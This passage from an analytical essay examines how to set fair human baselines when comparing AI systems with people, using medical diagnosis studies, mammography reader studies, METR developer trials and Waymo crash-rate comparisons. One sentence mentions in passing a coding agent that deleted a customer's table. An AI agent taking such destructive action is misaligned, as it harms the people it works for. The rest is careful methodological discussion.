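2. The doctor or AI asks questions or orders specific tests. A language model with access to the full case file replies, but gives only what the request would have revealed in practice.
3. If the published case doesn't include a test, the model invents a result consistent with the rest, so that a missing result can't serve as a clue.
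4. The doctor or AI commits to one diagnosis. Another language model grades it from 1 to 5 against the published answer, and 4 or above counts as correct.

Each visit cost a notional $300, and each test had a price from an American health system's list. The automated referees seem to have worked reasonably well. Doctors who reviewed 508 of the replies found eight possible problems and no leaked diagnoses. When the automated grader and human graders disagreed, the automated one was usually too strict.

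Twenty-one doctors from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, took part. All were generalists, 17 of them in primary care. They typed their requests into an interface built for the study. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources.

MAI-DxO uses a language model to play five doctors with different jobs, such as choosing tests, objecting to the leading theory and watching the cost.

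| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 with a simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft AI's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, led with the 85.5% result. The version that scored 85.5% ordered more than twice as much testing per case as the doctors did. The budget version is a better match for the doctors, and it still got four times as many cases right as they did.

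### How much of the gap survives

Some obvious objections to the comparison make little difference to the result. The doctors saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI figures cover all 304, but the AI did slightly better on those 56 than on the full set. MAI-DxO without a budget scored 83.9% on them, 64 percentage points higher than the doctors. It could also send several requests at once, while the doctors sent theirs one by one, but it scored exactly the same when it had to send them one by one too. Most of the 56 cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers can't explain much of the lead either.

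The ban on searching is more serious because it removed the reference works a generalist would turn to when faced with a rare disease. A doctor who half-remembers a condition that thickens the tissue around the kidneys can find its name in a few minutes at work, but in the study had to remember it. Nori and colleagues had a sensible reason for the ban, since the cases are online and a doctor could have found the answer by typing in the symptoms. But an offline reference library with these cases removed would have prevented cheating while disadvantaging the doctors less.

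Effort may matter too. Nori and colleagues set the doctors no time limit but asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and the doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Those who ordered more tests tended to be more accurate. A doctor with a seriously ill patient would presumably spend longer, and a generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist.

Still, I would be surprised if these changes closed the gap. The best evidence is that the most accurate doctor got 41% right, less than GPT-4o scored with a simple prompt. It's fair to conclude that in 2025 the system was much better at these puzzles than a generalist working alone from memory. The claim that it was "four times as accurate as doctors" needs more caution, because that ratio depends heavily on a human score that the conditions pushed down.

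Hospital teams had already solved these cases, using specialists, laboratories and perhaps weeks of work to reach the published diagnoses. Crediting those teams with 100% would be just as unfair, because the journal chose cases that had an answer. But their success shows how far one generalist with a chat window falls short of medicine's best effort. Nori and colleagues ask whether such systems should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team.

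### Doctors who kept their usual resources

McDuff and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, used 302 cases from the same journal series but let doctors look things up. Twenty doctors read whole cases and listed up to ten possible diagnoses. Their lists included the right one about a third of the time when they worked from memory, and 44.4% of the time when they used search engines and their usual medical references. Google's language model reached 59.1% alone, and doctors with both the model and search reached 51.7%, according to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*.

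Looking things up therefore added about 11 points. If it had helped Microsoft's doctors as much, they would have scored about 31% against the system's 84%. The AI would still lead by more than 50 points, but it would be less than three times as accurate. This estimate is rough, because naming one diagnosis after choosing the tests is harder than including it in a list of ten. The AI's lead was much smaller in McDuff and colleagues' study, but Google's model was older and weaker, so the smaller lead doesn't show that resources close most of the gap.

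Goh and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this kind of comparison in *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning*. Fifty doctors had an hour for up to six written cases. All could use their ordinary references, and half could also use GPT-4. The graders gave credit for the reasoning as well as the final answer. Doctors without GPT-4 scored 74% and doctors with it scored 76%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone, given a prompt the researchers wrote, scored 92%.

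In a 2025 trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues moved from diagnosis to decisions about what to do next, and again let all 92 doctors use their references. Doctors without GPT-4 scored 35.7%, those with it scored 43.0%, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. This time the tool clearly helped, but its users also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so some of the benefit may have come from thinking longer.

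These two trials make the conclusion from Microsoft's study more believable, because AI matched or beat doctors who had their references. But both trials used only a few well-organised written cases, and an advantage on those may not carry over to a patient who gives several versions of the same story.

### The same radiologists in the clinic and the laboratory

A better way to measure the effect of test conditions is to have people repeat, in a test, decisions they already made in their real work. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) did this with nine experienced radiologists in *The "laboratory" effect*. Each radiologist reread mammograms they had previously read in the clinic, mixed with others that the group had not seen. The sets contained an unusually high share of abnormal cases. On average, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another there.

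If this is typical, many reader studies set the human baseline too low. A program receives much the same image in the laboratory as in clinical practice, so it would look better against radiologists tested in the laboratory than against the same radiologists at work.

Later work doesn't support a simple rule, though. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, had ten expert readers in Australia each reread about 200 of their own past examinations. Their median scores were higher in the test than in practice, although the rise in sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) was not statistically significant. Soh and colleagues suggest that Gur's radiologists may have done better in the clinic because they had computer-aided detection there but not in the laboratory.

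The choice of cases could also explain some of the improvement that Soh and colleagues found. Readers miss few cancers in ordinary work, but the researchers tried to include equal numbers of missed and caught cancers. This made the readers' record in practice look much worse than usual. Some of those misses were probably bad luck, so rereading the cases would raise the score even if the test conditions had no effect.

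Missing information seems to affect readers' test results more than where they take the test. When the Australian readers had the women's earlier mammograms, their test decisions agreed with their clinical ones almost as well as two identical tests agreed with each other (0.72 or 0.73, against 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). Without the earlier images, agreement fell to 0.69. *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* reviews past work and reports that earlier images mostly reduce false alarms without changing how many cancers readers find. *Radiologist Self-training* found no significant overall difference between Australian radiologists who took the same kind of test at a workshop and those who took it at their workplace.

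In a reader study, it is better to give the readers everything they would have in the clinic, and then compare a sample of their test decisions with their real ones. Adding a few points to the human score cannot correct the study. McKinney and colleagues avoided part of the problem in their 2020 mammography study by using decisions that radiologists had already made in practice.

### Testing the AI without its users

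The AI's test conditions can mislead too. In Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial, GPT-4 scored 92% alone, but doctors who had it scored 76%. A hospital that bought GPT-4 for its doctors because of the first score would have been disappointed by their results.

The gap was even larger when members of the public used chatbots. Bean and colleagues, in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave each medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

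When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the language models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

The conversations suggest why. Participants left out symptoms the model needed to know about. In most conversations the model mentioned a relevant condition, but often alongside wrong ones, and the participant picked a wrong one or forgot the relevant one. Simulated patients were a poor substitute for the participants because they got better results.

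A company could truthfully say that its model gave the right answer 95% of the time when tested alone and still offer the public nothing better than a search engine. In Firestone's terms, the model had the competence, but testing it alone left out what spoiled its performance. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond with better questions, but only another test with ordinary users can show whether that's enough.

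Testing the AI alone is the right condition if it will work alone, as with a program that reads scans automatically and sends the results to a queue. A test of a symptom checker for the public should include users, because the program may confuse them.

### Developers with and without AI

In software, the difficulty is now finding people to work without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial run in early 2025 by METR, the non-profit that measures AI's time horizon. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers kept their usual code, tools and standards, and the random assignment meant that skill couldn't explain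 a difference between the groups of tasks.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought AI had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

The result applies to developers who knew their projects extremely well and used the tools of early 2025, and it is out of date as a measure of what AI does for programmers. These developers would have said that taking away AI handicapped them, but on average they worked faster without it. The result is therefore still a good reason not to rely on people's own impressions when deciding which tools a human baseline should have.

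METR began a larger follow-up later in 2025 and described its problems in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too.

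Holding tasks back biases the result. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours unaided. AI cuts four of them to half an hour each and makes no difference to the other six, reducing the total from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, to avoid doing them by hand, the remaining seven take 14 hours unaided and 12.5 with AI, so the measured saving is only 11%.

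METR estimated that developers who returned from its first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true saving was probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI would help most were the most likely to be missing from the data.

Researchers who run trials of how AI affects people's work have the same difficulty. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run such trials. They reported that everyday AI use makes it hard to decide what a control group should have, and that people in the control group can easily get the AI they are supposed to do without. If some of them use it, the two groups become more alike and the AI looks less useful than it is.

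### Whether the unaided human still matters

An engineer working without AI is becoming an odd reference human for many software jobs. If the customer whose table the coding agent deleted had turned the agent down, they would probably have hired an engineer who used some other AI tool, so an unaided engineer no longer represents what the agent replaced. Including AI in the baseline can raise or lower it, as METR's first trial shows.

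Testing people without AI is still useful for some purposes. A hospital needs to know how its doctors would cope if the software went down, and whether years of using it have made them worse at working without it. Researchers who want to know whether an AI has reached some human ability also need to test people who aren't getting help from another AI. To find them, the researchers may have to pay well and accept that the volunteers are unusual.

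For most deployment decisions, though, the baseline should be a person with the tools they would otherwise have, and that baseline changes as the tools do. A comparison with "doctors using AI" in 2026 will mean little in 2028 unless the researchers record which AI the doctors had and how well they knew it. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that researchers often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they will use it after a few years of practice. A company choosing a tool for next month needs to know how well people use it now, while a regulator worried about misuse may need to know how well they will use it after that practice.

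A phased rollout is one way around the recruitment problem. If a company can't give a new tool to everybody at once, it can choose at random who gets it first and compare them with the people still waiting, so nobody has to give up a tool they already use. The comparison doesn't show what people could do without any AI, but the company rarely needs to know that.

### Choosing the conditions

The right conditions depend on what someone will do with the answer.

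| Decision | Conditions for the people | Conditions for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the AI should replace them | Their usual tools, colleagues, workload and existing AI | Working alone, with only the information it would get on the job |
| Whether to give them the AI | Their usual tools, with and without the new AI | In the hands of ordinary users |
| Whether the AI has a certain ability | Rested, motivated and practised in the format, with no AI | Good prompts and tools, with no access to the answers |
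| Whether a human would have avoided one failure | What the person on duty would have had at that moment | As it was running when it failed |

To apply this, a tester could go through the following steps:

1. Write down the decision and what will happen if the answer is not to use the AI. If that is "a general practitioner with a reference library and a specialist on the phone", test that.
2. List how the test differs from the job, for the people and for the AI separately. Include tools, time, pay, interruptions, format and who gathered the information.
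3. Remove the limits that only the test imposes, and keep those that belong to the job. Tired night-shift doctors should stay tired if the AI would replace them on the night shift.
4. Where a limit has to stay, measure its effect. Microsoft could have given half its doctors an offline library and reported both scores.
5. Have a few people from the job try the test first. They would probably have spotted that "Continue home meds" scored zero.
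6. Compare some of the test results with the same people's real work. If the two differ, find out why before blaming or crediting the AI.
7. Publish the conditions next to the score, including which AI tools the people could use and on what date.

A small clinic that wants help with puzzling cases might not have the resources for all this. It could still do the first three steps with a dozen of its own past patients, giving its doctors their normal references and half an hour each. Twelve patients are too few to show whether the AI or the doctors are more accurate, but they may reveal that the AI needs test results the clinic can't get until the following week.

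## Comparing crash rates on the same roads and by the same count

Researchers can test doctors on the same cases, but they can't give driverless taxis and human drivers the same traffic. The two groups may drive in different places and at different times, and different people record their crashes under different rules. To compare crash rates fairly, researchers therefore have to adjust the data afterwards to match where and when each group drove, and to count both groups' crashes by the same rule.

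The choice of which incidents to count can affect the comparison more than the choice of roads. Depending on what is counted, Waymo's fleet can look 83% worse or 88% better than human drivers over the same 50 million miles.

### What each side counts as a crash

Most American data on human crashes come from police reports. Drivers generally have to report a crash that injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage, but the threshold varies by state and many people ignore the requirement. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) cites federal estimates that police records miss 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of crashes that injure someone.

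Companies that run automated cars follow a different rule, a federal order called the Standing General Order, which has required them to report crashes to NHTSA since 2021. Until June 2025, it covered almost any physical contact, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. The companies risk trouble with the regulator if they leave something out, and their cars' sensors can detect bumps a person might miss.

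A comparison can also mislead by counting crashes for humans but crashed vehicles for robotaxis. Waymo gives the example of two people who each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but looks twice as bad if an analyst divides the human crashes, rather than the crashed vehicles, by the miles. For the United States in 2022, the two methods give 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

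### The insurers' study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made the most useful independent comparison so far. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund. They started with the 1,692 records that companies had filed under the federal order between July 2021 and December 2024, and had 977 incidents after removing updates and duplicates. They cut these to 736 by removing incidents that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car.

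For each crash, three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, "absent expensive automation sensors and prominent names printed on the sides of vehicles". They included this condition because a light knock can break a costly sensor that an ordinary car doesn't have. They answered yes, maybe or no, relying mainly on the company's written account. They always answered yes if an airbag deployed, and thought a police report unlikely if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. Two of the three had to agree on an answer, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

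The question excludes incidents too small to require a report, as well as those that people are supposed to report but usually don't.

Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. For the human baseline, they used police-reported crashes in the urban areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin in the years when Waymo drove there. They left out interstates and freeways, which driverless Waymos did not yet use. Waymo had 64 crashes that were or may have been reportable in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million over 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, a ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

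Nearly all of the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64 crashes, because the human count is about 900,000. For a count of $n$ crashes, an approximate interval runs from the ratio divided by $e^{1.96/\sqrt{n}}$ to the ratio multiplied by that factor. With 64 crashes the factor is about 1.3, which reproduces the published interval. The interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that researchers counted the wrong incidents.

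### How the count decides the verdict

Teoh and colleagues' tables show how much depends on their coding question. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents on public roads. The researchers answered the question "no" for 308, "maybe" for 39 and "yes" for 25.

| Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
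| Yes and maybe | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Yes only | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

The first row is unfair because it compares every scrape by a Waymo with only the human crashes that reached the police. The last row assumes that no ordinary driver would have reported any of the doubtful cases. Teoh and colleagues used the middle row, which counts every doubtful case against Waymo.

At the human rate, Waymo's mileage would have produced about 203 crashes. Waymo's count would reach that number only if 139 of the 308 dismissed incidents, or 45%, were ones that an ordinary driver would have reported. A few misjudged incidents wouldn't reverse the result, but they could easily change its size.

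The researchers may have dismissed too many incidents. As a check, they looked for mentions of police involvement in the federal data. Across all companies, they found them for 16% of the incidents they had coded "no", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 68% of those coded "yes". The "no" group is so large that 16% of it is about 92 incidents. Adding the other two groups gives about 180 incidents with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted as possibly reportable, although they suggest that the true level of reporting may be even lower than their estimate. If Waymo's driverless incidents followed the same pattern, about 83 of them involved the police. That would be 1.7 per million miles, 59% below the human rate. Police sometimes turn up without filing a crash report, so 83 may be too high.

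Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar question to the federal reports. The model classed 26.8% of incidents as possibly reportable, compared with Teoh and colleagues' 21.6%. Raising Waymo's 64 crashes in the same proportion gives about 79, or 61% below the human rate. Jang considers 26.8% a minimum because the companies' accounts often omit facts that appear elsewhere in the same report. The model returned a "no" for 46% of the incidents that named a police agency when the written account never mentioned the police.

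A rule that needs no judgement, such as counting crashes after which a vehicle was towed, can be worse than one that does. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Companies collect a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When Jang treated any tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes made up ten times as large a share of the automated cars' serious crashes as of the humans'. When only the other vehicle's tow counted, none of those reversing crashes qualified as serious.

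### Matching the cities

The study's human drivers drove 41% of their miles in Los Angeles, compared with 10% for Waymo. If human crash rates differ between cities, the overall human rate of 4.06 could be the wrong rate to compare with Waymo's.

| | Waymo's share of miles | Humans' share of miles | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Humans' crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 56% | 43% | 1.10 | 4.63 |
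| San Francisco | 32% | 12% | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 10% | 41% | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 1% | 4% | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The remedy is to ask how many crashes human drivers would have had on Waymo's mix of cities. If $m_c$ is Waymo's mileage in city $c$, in millions, and $h_c$ is the human crash rate there, the answer is

$$\sum_c m_c h_c = 28.2 \times 4.63 + 16.0 \times 2.40 + 5.2 \times 4.01 + 0.6 \times 3.48 \approx 192$$

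The expected 192 human crashes over 50 million miles come to about 3.8 per million, instead of 4.06. Waymo had 64 crashes, so its rate is now 67% lower than the human rate instead of 68%. The change is small because Waymo drove a disproportionate share of its miles in both Phoenix, where the human rate is high, and San Francisco, where it is low.

Matching the years as well raises the human rate to 4.1. That figure is less reliable because Phoenix's recorded human mileage fell by almost a fifth in 2024, which Teoh and colleagues suspect reflects a data error or a change in reporting.

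The city results vary widely. Waymo looks bad in Austin, but it had only two crashes there, and the true rate could be anything from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. It may look too good in Phoenix because Arizona requires a police report for damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas. Phoenix police may therefore record minor human crashes that Los Angeles police would never hear about.

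### Differences inside a city

San Francisco's human rate is low partly because the study's "San Francisco" includes Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo drove mostly in the city itself, so this mismatch probably made it look worse than it was. Kusano and colleagues' 2023 paper used San Francisco county alone and put the rate for passenger vehicles on its surface streets at 5.86 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, more than twice the IIHS figure. Against that baseline, Waymo's rate of 1.56 would be 73% lower instead of 35%.

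Other mismatches, such as the difference in speed limits, are harder to assess. About 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. The limit is missing for 24% of the human crashes, but leaving those out raises the 8% only to 10%. A fifth of the human crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had none.

These figures are shares of crashes, and nobody has published either side's mileage by speed limit, so they don't show that Waymo had the easier roads. A slow street in a city centre has more junctions, parked cars and pedestrians than a fast suburban road, so it may well produce more crashes per mile, though usually less severe ones. The difference in roads could bias the comparison of total crashes either way, but it is more likely to make Waymo look safer than it is when researchers compare injuries.

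Weather has little effect on the comparison. In 2023 Waymo's driverless service did not operate in heavy rain or thick fog, but only 5% of the human crashes happened on wet roads. Removing those crashes but keeping all the miles would lower the human rate only from 4.06 to 3.86.

*Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), written by five Waymo employees, proposed a finer correction. The method weights the human crash rate in each area of a county by the miles the automated fleet drives there, as the calculation above does for cities. A fleet that drives mostly where people crash often is therefore compared with a higher human rate.

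Waymo's published figures use this method's adjustment for location but don't adjust for time of day, because the public data on human mileage are yearly averages. People crash more per mile late at night. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than people do, which seems plausible for a taxi service, the human baseline is too low and the comparison is unfair to Waymo. Correcting for the hour would also bring more drunk and tired drivers into the baseline, making it better suited to a comparison with average drivers than with attentive ones.

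A human baseline adjusted to match where the fleet drives can also change from one release to the next. In figures through March 2026, Waymo put the injury crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco at 7.25 per million miles, and three months later it put the rate at 6.71. A change in where Waymo's cars drove is a likelier explanation than human drivers improving that much in a few months.

### Waymo's own comparison

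Teoh and colleagues cut the company's count down to what people would report. Waymo instead raises the human count to include crashes that people didn't report. If police records miss 32% of injury crashes, they contain the other 68%, so

$$\text{estimated injury rate} = \frac{\text{police-reported injury rate}}{1 - 0.32}$$

This makes the human rate about 47% higher. The main peer-reviewed comparison is Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. According to Jang's summary, Waymo's largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle crashes with injuries also fell significantly.

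Waymo's latest figures use the same methods and cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, in five areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Only the first row includes the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would be 74%. The correction is reasonable but rough, since it relies on a national estimate and, as Waymo acknowledges, reporting may vary by city. The airbag comparison doesn't need this estimate. If people don't report some airbag crashes, the human rate in that row is too low and Waymo's real advantage is larger.

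The last row is based on very few crashes. Waymo had about three, where the baseline predicts 58. That is strong evidence of a large reduction in serious injuries, but how many miles it would take to show anything about deaths alone is a separate question.

These choices add up. The human injury rate in San Francisco is a good example, because four defensible methods give four very different numbers.

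| How researchers measured the human injury rate in San Francisco | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| Police reports, whole urban area including Oakland (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.3 |
| Police reports, San Francisco county only, 2022 | 4.0 |
| The same, with an allowance for unreported crashes | 5.8 |
| Waymo's latest figure, also weighted by where its cars drive | 6.7 |

The highest rate is about five times the lowest. The years and some other details differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of each step exactly. Narrowing the area makes the biggest difference and is the easiest step to defend, since Waymo wasn't driving in Oakland during the period Teoh and colleagues studied.

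### Minor bumps and human taxi drivers

Crash rate estimates vary most between methods for minor contact. Kusano and colleagues' 2023 paper listed two human baselines for San Francisco that include any property damage. One, which scales up police reports to allow for unreported crashes, is 10.5 crashes per million miles, and the other is 64.9.

The higher figure comes from *Establishing a crash rate benchmark using large-scale naturalistic human ridehail data* (2023), a University of Michigan report by Flannagan and colleagues. They studied cars fitted with recording equipment that covered 5.6 million miles in San Francisco, mostly for ride-hailing. In studies of this kind, software flags events such as hard braking and people check the recordings, so the count includes bumps that no driver would report to the police or an insurer.

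Ride-hail drivers are in some ways the best match for a robotaxi because they do the same job on the same streets. But their crash rate is a useful comparison only if small contacts are detected and recorded the same way for both. In about 41% of the collisions Waymo reports, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph, and nobody knows how many equally gentle contacts are in the human figures. Kusano and colleagues called the comparison for any property damage inconclusive. Waymo says no public data on taxi or ride-hail drivers cover the more serious outcomes well enough to provide a baseline.

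*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo had 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter of 2026 under California's rule, which counts any contact. That is higher than the human rate of 4.06 in the IIHS study, but much lower than either San Francisco figure for any property damage. Anyone quoting such a number should say which human crashes it is compared with.

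### The RAVE checklist

Researchers have tried to agree on how to handle these problems. The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, published in 2025, is for studies that compare the crash records of automated cars and people. Its recommendations include reconciling differences in crash reporting and matching driving conditions as closely as the data allow. Waymo says the checklist is being developed into an international standard.

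The checklist also recommends giving crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. In one of its examples, one automated car goes 1 million miles between crashes where people go 750,000, and another goes 500,000 where people go 250,000. Measured in miles per crash, both cars improve on people by 250,000, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than people and the second has 50% fewer.

Teoh and colleagues cite the checklist as a reason for counting their "maybe" cases. Two of them, Teoh and Kidd, helped write it with several Waymo researchers. The IIHS study's agreement with Waymo's results is therefore less independent than it would be if the researchers had never worked together, particularly as both use Waymo's mileage and the reports that Waymo files. This doesn't make the study unreliable, and experts on such a narrow subject have often worked together.

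### Cars with nobody in them

A human-driven car always contains at least one person who could be hurt. Of Waymo's 64 possibly reportable crashes, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Nobody was hurt in 25 of those 31 crashes (81%), compared with 18 of the 33 (55%) in which the Waymo had passengers. An automated fleet could therefore have a lower injury rate than human drivers even if it drove exactly as they do.

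Empty cars explain only a small part of the difference in injury rates. If all 64 crashes had injured people as often as the 33 with passengers did, about 29 would have involved known or possible injuries, instead of 21. Waymo's rate for such crashes would rise from 0.42 to 0.58 per million miles, which is still 66% lower than the human rate of 1.71, counted the same way.

Jang's estimate that empty cars account for about 42% of a gap does not contradict this, because that gap is in how often a crash injures someone, not in how often the cars crash. Among fairly serious crashes in 2021 to 2024, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raises the 28% to 44%. Cars carrying passengers may also drive on different streets and at different times from empty ones, so excluding empty cars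 can remove one bias and add another.

We should correct for empty cars when we want to know how well the car drives, but not when we want to know how many people get hurt, because a crash does hurt fewer people when the car is empty. But empty cars also add traffic. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider on board. At that rate, carrying a passenger one mile takes about 1.9 miles of driving.

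As an illustration, applying that share to the IIHS result turns 1.28 crashes per million miles driven into about 2.5 per million miles with a passenger. For a commuter who switches from driving to taking a robotaxi, the reduction would be about 39% instead of 68%. The adjustment would be smaller for someone who would otherwise take an ordinary taxi, since taxis also drive around empty.

### Criticism of the comparisons

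The result depends partly on how researchers sort very messy data, as the three counts of the same 372 incidents show. That dependence is a common source of suspicion, as in the headline of Hughes (2026), *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*. But only a very large error in the coding or the mileage would reverse the result. Waymo would have to have overstated its miles more than threefold to hide a crash rate equal to the human one.

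*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo replies that federal law requires it to report every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, and that NHTSA can investigate inconsistencies. It also publishes its mileage by area and a list of the incidents it counts, so outsiders can repeat the calculation, but they can't check the mileage themselves. The companies also redact parts of nearly all their written accounts. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require standard mileage reports from every operator.

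Quartz (2026) also notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. This is a good reason not to extend the results to country lanes or snowy cities, but a weaker objection to the comparison itself, because the human baseline comes from the same cities and leaves out freeways. Waymo's cars now drive on freeways too, and its researchers have prepared separate human baselines for them.

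There is little sign that robotaxis are hit from behind more often than human-driven cars, which critics might expect if automated cars brake oddly. The IIHS study found that other vehicles hit Waymos from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars. With only 13 such crashes, the confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, so the true rate could be about the same for both. Waymo's own figures, which cover more miles, show 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, though this kind of crash has fallen less than most others.

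### The conclusions that hold under every method

Insurance claims provide another check that doesn't rely on police reports or a researcher's reading of a company's account. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that compared liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers. Even compared with people driving only the newest cars, with modern safety equipment, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

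| Study | What it counted | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 7.1 million miles | Crashes with a police report | 55% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Crashes a reasonable person might report | 68% lower |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Crashes with an airbag deployment | 82% lower |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Crashes with any injury | 82% lower |
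| Insurance study, 25.3 million miles | Injury claims, all human drivers | 92% lower |

Waymo crashes less than half as often per mile as the average human driver in the same areas, by every method that leaves out trivial contacts. This holds even with the figures least favourable to Waymo. Its latest injury rate of 0.67 includes any alleged injury, while the IIHS human rate of 1.49 includes only injuries reported to the police. Waymo's rate is still 55% lower, although the years and cities don't match exactly.

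The studies also agree about some kinds of crash. Waymos rarely drive into the car in front. The IIHS study found two such crashes, a rate 91% below the human one. Waymos also have far fewer collisions at intersections and crashes that involve no other vehicle. The IIHS study had only three crashes with cyclists, too few to tell whether Waymo was better or worse, but Waymo's latest figures have nine crashes that injured cyclists where the baseline predicts 65.

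The exact percentage is much less certain, because figures like "82% fewer" and "68% fewer" depend on how the researchers counted crashes and drew the map. Nobody has reliably shown whether Waymos have fewer minor collisions than human drivers do.

The results also apply only to Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that in San Francisco, the driverless cars of Cruise, a rival that has since stopped operating them, had a higher crash rate than Waymo's. Cruise accounted for 41 of the possibly reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS study, but Teoh and colleagues didn't have Cruise's mileage, so they couldn't tell whether that was many or few.

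## Matching patients and programming tasks to real work

Unlike researchers who compare crash rates, those who test a medical program or a coding agent choose the cases themselves, and these are seldom a representative sample of the real work. A radiologist at a screening clinic may read hundreds of normal mammograms before seeing a cancer, while half the mammograms in a reader study may show one.

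### Why researchers pack test sets with disease

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. Even at six per 1,000, a study that wanted 50 cancers in their natural proportion would need about 8,300 mammograms. Radiologists in one experiment took about three hours to read 100, so each reader would need about 250 hours. If the study instead combines the 50 cancers with 50 normal mammograms, each reader can finish in an afternoon.

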